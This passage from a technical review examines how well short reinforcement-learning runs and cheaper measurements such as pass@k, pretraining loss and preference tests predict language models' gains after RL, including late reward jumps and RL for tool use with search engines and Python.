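After 200 steps the models are 0.6 points apart, which is well within the noise of a 500-problem test, yet one will eventually score almost twice as high as the other. Extending each curve in a straight line from its slope at step 200 gives a forecast for step 20,000 of 37% for model 1 and 43% for model 2. The first forecast is fairly close, but the second is 35 points too low. An S-shaped curve is steepest around its midpoint and flatter near the bottom and the ceiling, so a line fitted to the first few steps tends to underestimate later scores.

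Khatri and colleagues forecast ceilings successfully, but from much longer runs. Their project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights already trained with SFT on reasoning examples. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, or about 1,000 steps, because the reward rises quickly there and some runs stall or become unstable. They fitted the curve to the next part and checked it against the rest. For their standard runs, they used data up to 8,000 GPU-hours to predict performance at 16,000. They predicted from 50,000 to 100,000 for the longest run, and from 16,000 to 45,000 for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. The predictions matched closely, and they estimated the error in the ceiling at about 2 points from three repeats of the standard run.

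According to Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves, though, the models had already made about 90% of their eventual gain when the forecasts began. In the standard run, the curve's midpoint came at about 2,500 GPU-hours, less than a third of the way through the data used for the fit. The forecasts therefore predicted the end of a curve that was already flattening. A run of 200 steps with 2,048 rollouts each would end after about half as many rollouts as they usually left out of their fits.

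The estimate also depends on the type of curve fitted. On the 100,000-hour run, the power law that researchers usually fit to pretraining gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and 74% when the data started at 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the model levelled off at about 65%. These fits used around 75 evaluations, each with 16 attempts at 1,000 problems. A short run scored at five points provides far too little data to estimate the S-shaped curve's ceiling, midpoint and steepness together.

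Shen and colleagues had the same problem. Only their 20-million-weight models trained long enough to level off. The estimated ceilings of those ten runs ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained checkpoints. The researchers estimate that finding the larger models' ceilings would have taken about ten times as much RL per run.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas. Both fit the observed part of the training curves almost perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show which one to trust further out. In mathematics, the paper finds that forecasts are reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. Forecasts vary more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. In the example above, doubling the larger budget would take checkpoint A from 14% to about 15% and checkpoint B from 15% to about 17%. The evidence supports these much smaller gains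 better than a forecast of 22% against 29%.

The early leader can also fall behind when the training settings differ. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer responses raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5% but moved the midpoint, where a run has made half of its eventual gain, from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300. Their fitted curves put the model with longer responses at about 5% of its eventual gain after 2,500 GPU-hours. Small batches also looked better early and worse later. A developer who chooses settings by comparing short runs will tend to pick ones that learn fast and stop improving early.

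### Rewards that stay near zero and then jump

Some skills don't improve gradually. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language and wrote new puzzles in it, so that no model could have seen the problems before. They based the puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. In the main experiment, the model had to write a machine that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern. The starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

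Training with a reward for complete solutions made no progress, because there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. Starting from a checkpoint of this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

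A developer with a budget of 200 steps would have got a negative result from any of these runs. The first was flat from the start, and the second stopped improving at around step 100 with almost no complete solutions. The third would still have been about 250 steps short of the jump. Giving partial credit, the usual response to a flat curve, would have produced a second flat curve.

A score plotted on a linear scale can look flat while it is growing exponentially. Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and RL doubles that rate every 50 steps. After 200 steps the rate is 0.16%, which looks like zero on a chart, but it reaches about 5% after 450 steps and about 41% after 600. With 2,048 rollouts per step, the number of correct ones would have risen from one every five steps to about three per step by step 200. Plotting that number on a logarithmic scale would show the growth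 long before the average score did. Sun and colleagues don't report whether their model's success rate grew this way, so the method might not have worked on their task.

Theory gives a reason to expect jumps in reward on problems with many steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns short problems first and longer ones later. It proves that at each new length, the reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. At first, the few rewards on longer problems come mostly from lucky guesses with flawed reasoning, which carry no useful information. Meanwhile, the model's internal features keep improving until it can produce fully correct solutions often enough for the reward to reinforce them. If real models behave like this, the reward can be flat while the model is making progress.

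Late jumps are documented in only a few settings. Sun and colleagues saw them with other models and in other problem domains, but their main case was an artificial task with one key strategy to discover, and the jump needed a carefully staged reward. Qwen2.5-3B's sudden gain on Countdown came early enough to appear in most short runs, and DeepSeek's late jump followed a deliberate change to the maximum response length. On ordinary math problems, Khatri and colleagues' stable runs followed smooth curves for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But smooth averages may partly hide jumps. If a test mixes fifty kinds of problem and the model masters each one suddenly at a different time, the overall score still rises steadily. Scoring each kind separately would show the jumps.

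None of these studies measured how often a late jump follows a flat start when RL begins directly from a base checkpoint. A flat short run is therefore weak evidence that a skill is out of reach, and it is weakest for tasks that need many correct steps in a row or a single unfamiliar trick. The developer should report a negative result with its conditions, for example "no improvement in 200 steps with 2,048 rollouts per step and a reward for complete solutions only". If the skill matters enough, the developer should give one or two checkpoints a much longer run and a staged reward before concluding that the skill is absent.

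### Does RL work on early checkpoints?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that starting RL earlier in training is "both feasible and, in several respects, preferable to the current standard", while Shen and colleagues conclude that RL from weakly pretrained checkpoints brings limited gains. These conclusions can both be right, because the two groups compared RL with different things.

Bansal and colleagues compared RL with SFT on the same checkpoint, whereas Shen and colleagues fixed the total compute and compared RL with more pretraining. Bansal and colleagues' settings for grade-school math imply about 25 million rollouts per run. If responses averaged 300 tokens, one run would use as much compute as pretraining on about 12.5 billion more tokens, by Shen and colleagues' count of operations. That would give a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens about four times as much pretraining in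 total. RL could raise the checkpoint's score from 2% to 18% and still be a worse use of the compute than more pretraining.

The studies also used different data and tests. Bansal and colleagues pretrained on math-heavy text and had their clearest early successes on grade-school problems. Shen and colleagues' chess models learned from game records, which contain moves but no written reasoning. The law describes those models' scores on harder puzzles.

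Bansal and colleagues' comparison is relevant to a developer who wants to know what an early checkpoint can already do, whether or not the run was a good use of compute. Shen and colleagues' results matter more for predicting the finished model from an early checkpoint. Later checkpoints score higher and have steeper slopes, so an early checkpoint's curve will usually underestimate what the same RL run would achieve at the end of pretraining.

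### Keeping a forecast within its evidence

The safest forecast from a 200-step run is for about 400 steps. Steps 25, 50, 100 and 200 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the developer can fit a line to the scores at those steps, starting where the curve begins to move. If the scores after 50, 100 and 200 steps are 9%, 12% and 15%, each doubling adds 3 points, so the forecast for 400 steps is 18%. If the curve hasn't moved by step 200, there is no slope to extend, and forecasting no improvement would only repeat the flat result.

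The single long run used to measure what the short runs miss can also test this method, if the developer scores it at 400 steps as well as at 2,000. If the score at 400 matches the forecast to within noise, the developer has some reason to trust the method on the other checkpoints. The score at 2,000 shows whether the line still holds that far out. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may not be typical of the earliest ones, where results vary most between seeds, so a second long run from an early checkpoint is a good use of any spare budget.

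## Whether cheaper measurements can replace the run

Running RL on every checkpoint with four seeds takes far more compute than testing the checkpoints as they are. A measurement that needs no training could replace the runs if it ranked checkpoints the same way. Several measurements predict fairly well how checkpoints rank by their scores after RL. They are much worse at predicting how much a checkpoint will gain, and some checkpoints that solve no problems when tested before RL still improve.

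### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss takes almost no extra compute to obtain, because developers already measure it on held-out text. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues used it to predict the score of a left-out RL run to within about a point. After SFT but before RL, the models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.92 with loss, and pass@k tracked loss more closely at larger values of k.

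These results suggest that a developer could run RL on only four or five checkpoints spread across pretraining, fit a curve that predicts the score after RL from the loss, and use it to estimate scores for the remaining checkpoints. This is an inference from models that had SFT before RL, and nobody appears to have tested it with RL run directly on base checkpoints.

The fitted chess curve is steep. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the predicted score by about 2.7 points, so the developer has to measure every checkpoint's loss on the same large sample of text.

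The plan also fails if the relationship between loss and the response to RL changes from one checkpoint to the next. The loss on ordinary web text probably would not have shown the jump in the response to RL that Mao and colleagues saw at the start of mid-training. This is another reason to run RL on at least one checkpoint from before any change in the data and one from after it. If the results disagree, the developer should fit the checkpoints from before and after the change separately.

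### Pass@k before training

Sampling 128 answers to each of 500 problems uses about 3% of the compute of a 200-step RL run. Bansal and colleagues plotted each base checkpoint's pass@k, measured with eight solved examples in the prompt, against its pass@k after RL. On both GSM8K and MATH, checkpoints that scored higher before RL generally scored higher after it. They suggest that base pass@k could be a lightweight test of whether RL will help.

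That relationship is partly expected, because later checkpoints are better both before and after RL. It also can't predict the result of a single run started from one of the earliest checkpoints, because success there depended on the seed.

How well pass@k after SFT predicts performance after RL depends a lot on k. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, used more than a million GPU-hours to test whether a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They fine-tuned many versions of two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, and then ran RL on each version. One set of experiments varied the number of worked solutions and the number of passes through them, and the other varied which solutions were used, for example only the shortest or the longest. The table shows the rank correlation between each measurement and pass@1 after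 RL.

| What varied in SFT | Measurement before RL | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions and passes | Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Number of solutions and passes | Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Number of solutions and passes | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Choice of solutions | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was misleading because some kinds of SFT raised it without preparing the model for RL. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes through the same solutions, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. The loss on held-out solutions also climbed, a sign of overfitting. Training on the shortest solutions raised pass@1 faster than training on a random selection, but those models scored lower after RL.

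Held-out loss helps only when every version trains on the same kind of solutions. Otherwise, the loss also reflects how much the training solutions differ from the held-out ones, so Kang and colleagues did not use it in the second set.

These correlations come from models that had already been instruction-tuned. Kang and colleagues left out the study's only base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, because its versions reached similar scores after RL regardless of their SFT, which left little difference to predict. The case for pass@64 on raw checkpoints therefore still depends mostly on Bansal and colleagues' plot.

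Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores. In the first set, pass@64 ranked the Mistral versions almost perfectly but explained only 57% of the variation in their final scores. Kang and colleagues recommend running RL on a few versions and fitting a line to the results. The plan for pretraining loss uses RL in the same way.

### Checkpoints that score zero

Pass@k is least informative when it is zero. For this case, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* offers a measure that is better because it also accounts for the size of the planned run. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. They then ran GRPO and recorded whether each model learned to switch.

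For each problem, they calculated the probability that at least one attempt in a group would switch and win, then added these probabilities over all the groups in the run to get the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, about one in ten succeeded when that number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch on any of the nine puzzle rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence about the model. At one level of rarity, no run succeeded at the usual budget. The expected number of successful groups implied that about 15 of 20 runs would succeed with four to eight times the budget, and 15 did.

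A developer can do the same calculation for a checkpoint. A run of 200 steps, with 256 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, has 51,200 groups of rollouts. If the model solved each problem about once in 11,700 attempts, the expected number of successful groups would be 35. At that rate, 64,000 test attempts would contain only five or six correct answers, so a score of zero on a small test can't rule out a successful run.

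The threshold of 35 shouldn't be carried over to language models, though. Even in the puzzle world, it changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's size. In mathematics, successes may also come from many different methods, and some are lucky guesses. The total number of successful groups still matters for language models, so finding no successes in testing means less when the planned run is large.

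*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives a clear example of a misleading zero. The task combined two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. Qu used SFT to teach three small models each operation, but never showed them a combination. All three then performed each operation almost perfectly, but solved none of 150 new combined problems in 64 attempts at each.

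After 150 updates of GRPO, two of the models still scored zero. The third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 47.6% on a single attempt. Qu found that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. At that rate, about 64% of 150-problem tests would contain no solvable problems. Measuring pass@k on a large sample of the training problems is therefore safer than using a small test set.

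Qu also tested measuring component skills instead of whole solutions. The two models that failed knew both operations, so knowing them was not enough. Other checkpoints failed the isolated test of the second operation but used it correctly inside complete solutions. Qu concludes that the experiments do not show that testing components adds anything to pass@k.

### Ranking good answers above bad ones

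Pass@k only works when a program can check the answers, so it can't be used for tasks such as medical advice and creative writing. For such tasks, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a base model can recognise a good answer. A base model that is bad at writing well-organised replies may still be able to tell which of two replies is better.

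The measurement uses 28,683 pairs of answers in four areas: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. For each question, one language model wrote an answer that met every item on a checklist, and another checked it. The first model then wrote a second answer of similar length that failed one to five items. The base model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer.

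Li and colleagues scored 16 base models from various families, with 4 billion to about a trillion weights, and compared the scores with those of their instruction-tuned versions. The correlations were above 0.90. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with performance after instruction tuning.

Much of this agreement could come from size, since the models differ in size by a factor of about 250 and larger models tend to do better at both tasks. Checkpoints from one pretraining run are all the same size, so the correlation among them could be much lower. The instruction-tuned versions also went through their developers' full training, which includes SFT and several kinds of data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of RL.

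Li and colleagues ran a small RL check, training Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B for 200 steps on medical questions, with the checklists used for the reward. The final ranking matched the ranking before training, with the 4B model ahead of the 7B model. The result is useful because size alone would have given the wrong order, but three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

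The weaker models' scores also look odd. Qwen2.5-7B chose the better medical answer in 40.7% of the easiest pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It may have lost points by failing to give a readable choice, in which case the test partly measures the same formatting problems that RL fixes quickly.

### Predicting which problems will improve

A developer may also want to know which problems RL will help a checkpoint solve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Xiaoxian Duan used existing models to test how predictable this is. The study covers 18 training runs on two 1.5-billion-weight starting models. Sixteen used RL, and in the other two Duan distilled one of the RL-trained models.

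Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long reasoning, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan tested the trained models on up to 1,532 competition problems, after removing any that matched several public RL training sets. Each trained model made 64 attempts per problem, and the starting models usually made 256. The analysis concentrates on problems that a starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math, it leaves out problems on which more than a quarter of the starting model's attempts had no final answer, to avoid counting formatting gains.

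No prediction can match the results of these runs perfectly, because part of each result is specific to one run. Duan therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any prediction made before training could be expected to reach. The calculation splits the runs into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and measures the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Since the average of all the runs is more reliable than the average of half of them, a standard formula adjusts for this:

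$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{R}$$

R is the reliability of the full average. If the two halves correlate at 0.65, R is 0.79 and the ceiling is 0.89. The ceiling is below 1 because the average still contains some noise, which even a perfect prediction of what the runs have in common would not capture.

The ceilings for independent runs were 0.89 and 0.90. Different research groups, using different training data and settings, had improved their models on largely the same problems. The result held on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. The ceilings fell only to 0.80 and 0.84 when the two halves used separate measurements of the starting score.

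Duan then tested signals that a developer could compute before training. Some measured the probability that the starting model assigned to correct solutions written by a larger model from the same family. The table shows how strongly each signal correlated with the average gain.

| Signal before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
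| Average token log-probability in a correct solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of a whole correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All signals combined | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling for these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Squaring a correlation and dividing by R gives the share of the predictable variation that a signal explains. For the change in accuracy during training, the best signals explained 0.30 of this variation for the first model and 0.24 for the second. For accuracy after training, the shares were 0.54 and 0.58. Final accuracy is much easier to predict than the change because it includes what the model could already do. This is also a reason for caution about the high correlations for loss and pass@64, which are correlations with final scores.

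The starting pass rate might look like a better predictor on a wider range of problems, since the analysis covers only a narrow band of low pass rates. On the DeepSeek model, Duan found that pass rate predicted final accuracy well at every level, but predicted gains only weakly wherever there was room to improve.

A model that had already been through RL gave the best predictions. When Duan held out one run at a time, the gains of a single trained model from another group correlated with the held-out run's gains at 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model. The trained model's advantage was smaller when the predictor and the held-out run's gains used separate measurements of the starting score. Its correlations were then 0.37 for the DeepSeek model and 0.28 for Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.28 and 0.21 for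 the best alternatives.

The pattern did not carry over from one starting model to the other. On 152 problems that both models solved sometimes but no more than half the time, their average gains correlated at only 0.25, even though DeepSeek made its model by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on longer worked solutions. Some of the difference may come from the test, which allowed the DeepSeek model about ten times as many tokens. Neighbouring checkpoints in pretraining are probably more alike than these two models, but nobody has measured whether RL improves them on the same problems.

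### Using a short run to predict a longer one

A new checkpoint has no earlier RL run to learn from, but a short run could provide one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Beyond Solvability*, a study of which training problems a model would learn from. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 math problems for 20 passes. They then trained a fresh copy on only 512 of them, also for 20 passes, and tested it on all 2,048. With 64 problems per step, the first run takes 640 steps and the second takes 160.

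The shorter run ranked the problems in nearly the same order as the longer one, with rank correlations of 0.940 for scores early in training and 0.876 for scores late in training. Problems that are easy at the start usually stay easy, so some of this agreement would have appeared even if the shorter run gave no useful information about gains.

A second experiment deals with that objection. Zhou and colleagues split problems that the model solved only about 0.15% of the time into two halves, according to how much the model improved on them in the short run. The starting pass rates of the two halves were almost identical. Training on the half with larger gains brought the model to 43.4% on a set of math benchmarks, compared with 33.8% for the other half. The short run therefore revealed a difference between the problems that their starting pass rates did not.

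In mathematics, using a short run on 256 problems to choose problems worked no better than choosing at random, while a run on 512 gave a modest improvement. The evidence comes from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proposes a way to predict the result of RL on a new reward without further training, by combining the output probabilities of models already trained with RL on other rewards. This could help a developer who changes the reward often, but it needs several RL-trained models, which a new checkpoint doesn't have.

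### When to run RL and when to sample

Few-shot pass@k is enough when a developer only wants to rank checkpoints from one pretraining run by the score they would reach after RL. The checkpoints should be trained on the same data mixture, the grader should be able to find their answers, and pass@k should be well away from both 0% and 100%. The developer can then use a few RL runs to check the ranking and turn it into approximate scores.

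RL is worth the compute when pass@k is close to zero, when poor formatting hides much of a checkpoint's skill, or when the data has just changed. It is also the better choice when the developer wants to know the gain itself, because measurements that need no training predict gains poorly.

One run is enough to show that a checkpoint can improve. For a later checkpoint, the average gain over several hundred problems in that run is also a reasonable first estimate. For an early checkpoint, runs with different seeds may succeed or fail completely, so the developer needs several runs even to estimate the average.

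Claims about individual problems always need several runs. In Duan's data, the effect shared across runs accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variation in a single run's gains. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, so more attempts per problem would hardly help. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the run. By the same kind of formula that gives the noise ceiling, averaging four runs would raise the shared portion to about 61% to 69%, and averaging eight to about 76% to 82%.

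Those figures apply to runs with different data and settings. Four seeds of one recipe will probably agree more closely because they also share the recipe. To claim that a checkpoint is ready to learn a particular kind of problem, and not just that one recipe teaches it, a developer should use different training problems or settings in at least one of the runs.

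## Testing multi-step tool use

Most of the runs described so far train a model to write a single answer, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web, and sees each result before choosing the next. Several groups have used direct RL to teach base models to use a Python interpreter or a search engine, with no worked examples and a reward only for the final answer. But their tasks usually need only a few tool calls, so the results are weak evidence about whether a short run can reveal skill at tasks that take hours.

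### The episode loop

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. Each rollout, or episode, runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the question and writes until it completes a search query, completes an answer or stops.
2. If it wrote a query, the training program searches a copy of Wikipedia, adds the three best passages to the text, and lets the model continue from there.
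3. If it gave an answer, the episode ends. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise.
4. If it did neither, the program adds a sentence telling it to rethink, and the model tries again.
5. The episode also ends when the model has used up a fixed number of actions.

The finished text mixes what the model wrote with what the search engine returned. If the update covered all of it, training would also push the model to produce the retrieved passages itself. Jin and colleagues therefore mask those passages, which means leaving them out of the update. Let m be 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for a token from the environment, and let L be the usual training term for a token. The rollout then contributes

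$$\frac{\sum_t m_t L_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The model still reads the passages, so they influence what it writes next. Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets with masking, and 34.3% without it.

Developers limit the number of turns mainly because tool calls slow training. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) used eight GPUs to train models to solve math problems with Python. A training step took 118 seconds without the tool, 237 seconds with one call allowed per problem and 288 seconds with two. The second call raised average accuracy by about 2 points, but most experiments allowed only one. At those speeds, a 200-step run would take about 52 GPU-hours without the tool and 105 with one call.

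The single reward at the end is the hardest part of the loop to learn from, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model takes nine sensible actions and then ruins the task with the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists working out which actions deserve credit in a long task among the field's unresolved challenges.

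### How success falls with length

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 10-step task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 7.7% | 0.004% |
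| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

With 8 rollouts per problem, a model that is 90% reliable per step would succeed at least once in about 65% of groups on 20-step tasks, but in only 4% on 50-step tasks. On 200-step tasks, a run of 410,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain no successes. Sparse rewards are therefore a problem again on long tasks, even for a model that is quite good at every step.

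The same improvement in skill produces different gains on tasks of different lengths. Raising the per-step success rate from 90% to 95% adds 24 percentage points to the success rate on 20-step tasks and 7 points on 50-step tasks. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore only fair on tasks of the same length.

Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. An agent that reads an error message can often fix its code, so one mistake doesn't have to make it fail the task. A bad early decision can also make every later step harder.

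### Code use in *Agent RL Scaling Law*

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes in detail how base models learned to use a tool from answer rewards alone. The researchers started from Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and let them run Python while solving math problems. The models saw no examples of tool use. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Most runs used PPO or Reinforce++, which, like GRPO, doesn't train a second network.

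The share of answers containing code fell at first, then rose well above its starting level, and the number of correct answers that used code rose with the reward. The researchers attribute the initial drop to the models' trouble writing working code early on. A run that stopped during the drop would suggest that the model was learning not to use the tool.

The models learned to call Python, but mostly did not learn to use it over several steps. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code ran it only once, even when more calls were allowed. The researchers suggest that early attempts at several calls received little reward because the code was poor, so training settled on a single good call.

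The researchers report trends and, despite the paper's title, do not fit an equation. They leave the mathematical form of the law to future work. With more training, the models used code more often, wrote longer answers and scored higher. Larger models and models allowed more calls also scored higher, though the benefit of extra calls shrank after four. The table shows percentage accuracy. The rows without tools for the two larger models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on text alone.

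| Model | Tool calls allowed | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 3.3 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.5B | 2 | 3.3 | 60.6 | 10.3 |
| 1.5B | 4 | 20.0 | 59.4 | 16.3 |
| 1.5B | 20 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| 7B | 0 | 16.7 | 82.2 | 18.9 |
| 7B | 20 | 50.0 | 80.2 | 31.0 |
| 32B | 0 | 40.0 | 90.6 | 35.9 |
| 32B | 4 | 46.7 | 89.4 | 38.2 |

The tool helped the 7B model on hard contests but not on MATH-500, and it helped the 32B model much less. The 32B rows also differ in training data and algorithm. The 7B model's score of 50.0% on AIME 2024 is probably higher than the method usually achieves, since the other 7B runs with the tool scored between 30.0% and 40.0%. A later comparison in the SimpleTIR paper lists the method's 7B model at 39.6%.

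The limit on calls also matters at test time. The researchers trained models with 2, 4 or 8 turns and tested each with 1 to 16. Models trained with more turns gained the most from a high test limit. With 16 turns at test time, the 8-turn model beat the 2-turn model by more than ten points on the AIME exams, but with only one turn it could be slightly worse. Changing the test limit could therefore reverse the ranking of two checkpoints.

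Two features of these runs would cause trouble on early checkpoints. The 7B model trained with Reinforce++ approached its best score at around step 400, and PPO needed more than 700 steps, so a 200-step run would end too early. The researchers also discarded every group in which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of rollouts were correct, so a checkpoint that solved each problem 2% of the time would keep only about one group in 4,000.

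### Starting from a base or an instruction-tuned model

ToRL, like *Agent RL Scaling Law*, used base models, but its models had already trained on a great deal of math. Li and colleagues applied GRPO to the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 steps, so a short run could detect the change. Much of the increase was probably a sharpening of existing behavior, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python in most of its answers in Shao and colleagues' tests.

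ToRL's 7B model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, against 26.7% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same tool. Li and colleagues give their model's average across five tests as 62.1%, but the five scores average 56.1%, which cuts its lead from 14.7 points to 8.6. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when code failed to run didn't help, and they suspect that it encouraged very simple code.

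*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models and allowed up to five turns, then ten. (Its results table lists ToRL as starting from an instruction-tuned model, which contradicts Li and colleagues' own account.) The table shows the results for the 7B model.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tool | 3.2 | 51.9 |
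| Base model, prompted to use Python | 1.7 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary multi-turn RL, best score in 1,000 steps | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Offering the untrained model Python as a tool cut its MATH-500 score by almost two-thirds. Training then raised the score by 70 points, but 34 of those points only brought it back to the model's score without Python. A developer should therefore measure the starting score both with and without the tool and count the gain from the higher one.

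Ordinary multi-turn RL did badly because training became unstable. Xue and colleagues trace this to the interpreter's output, which can look unlike anything in the pretraining text. After reading it, the model writes more erratically and picks very unlikely tokens, and each strange turn becomes input for the next. Clipping doesn't protect against this when a rollout fails. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the rollout's advantage. With the common clipping limit of 0.2, the training term is

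$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\right)$$

If the probability ratio ρ is 50 and the advantage A is +1, clipping limits the term to 1.2. If A is −1, the term is −50, and this one token can dominate the update. A token whose old probability was one in a million reaches a ratio of 50 when its probability rises to just one in 20,000.

Their remedy is to leave out of the update any rollout with a void turn, meaning a turn that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. This also stops the update from penalizing the good early turns of a rollout that later failed. But an early checkpoint may produce a void turn in most of its rollouts, which would leave little to train on, so the developer should report how many rollouts the filter removes.

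Search-R1 is the most useful of these studies for comparing starting points, because Jin and colleagues trained both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows average accuracy over the seven test sets.

| Starting model | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 43.1% | 35.0% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| 3B base | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 33.6% |

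The instruction-tuned models started higher and learned faster, but their final training reward was about the same as the base models'. A short run would therefore favour the instruction-tuned models and overstate the difference. At 7B, whether the base or instruction-tuned model was the better starting point for training depended on the algorithm.

During roughly the first 100 steps, the 7B base model learned to drop filler and follow the task's format. Its responses became much shorter, but its reward rose only slightly. It then began to search often, and its reward rose substantially. A 100-step run on this model would mostly have measured improvements in brevity and formatting.

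### What worked examples add

Some developers do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL and call this stage a cold start. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They took written solutions to math problems, used a language model to replace hand calculations with code and its output, and kept the solutions that still reached the right answer. After SFT on these examples, they trained the model for 400 steps of PPO with a Python interpreter.

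Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 40.9% after SFT and to 67.0% after RL with the interpreter. RL without the interpreter reached only 40.0%, in 1,080 steps. Feng and colleagues label the 26.7% row "Base Model", but that model had already been instruction-tuned.

A supervised start gives the model a working tool format and a rough idea of when to call tools, so RL has successes to reinforce from the beginning. It can also prevent collapse. *InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to reason in several structured rounds, reports that RL collapsed without a supervised start.

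The examples are a problem when the goal is to test a checkpoint. In ReTool, 14 of the 40 points came directly from SFT, and the other 26 came from RL on a model that had already seen how to solve problems with code. These figures don't show how many of the 26 points RL would have added without the examples. Xue and colleagues' 32B model, trained by direct RL, reached 59.9% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on AIME 2025, where ReTool reached 49.3%. The examples may therefore have mainly reduced the amount of training needed rather than added skill, although the two studies differ in other ways.

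Examples can also narrow what the model tries. Xue and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify correct solutions by the two 32B models. Their own model corrected an error in 38.0% of its solutions, compared with 25.8% for ReTool, and built up an answer over successive pieces of code in 46.5%, compared with 18.9%. *ASTER* (2026), which started from an already post-trained model, reports that examples with only one or two tool calls steered RL towards shallow checking, and that starting with such examples could be no better than starting with none.

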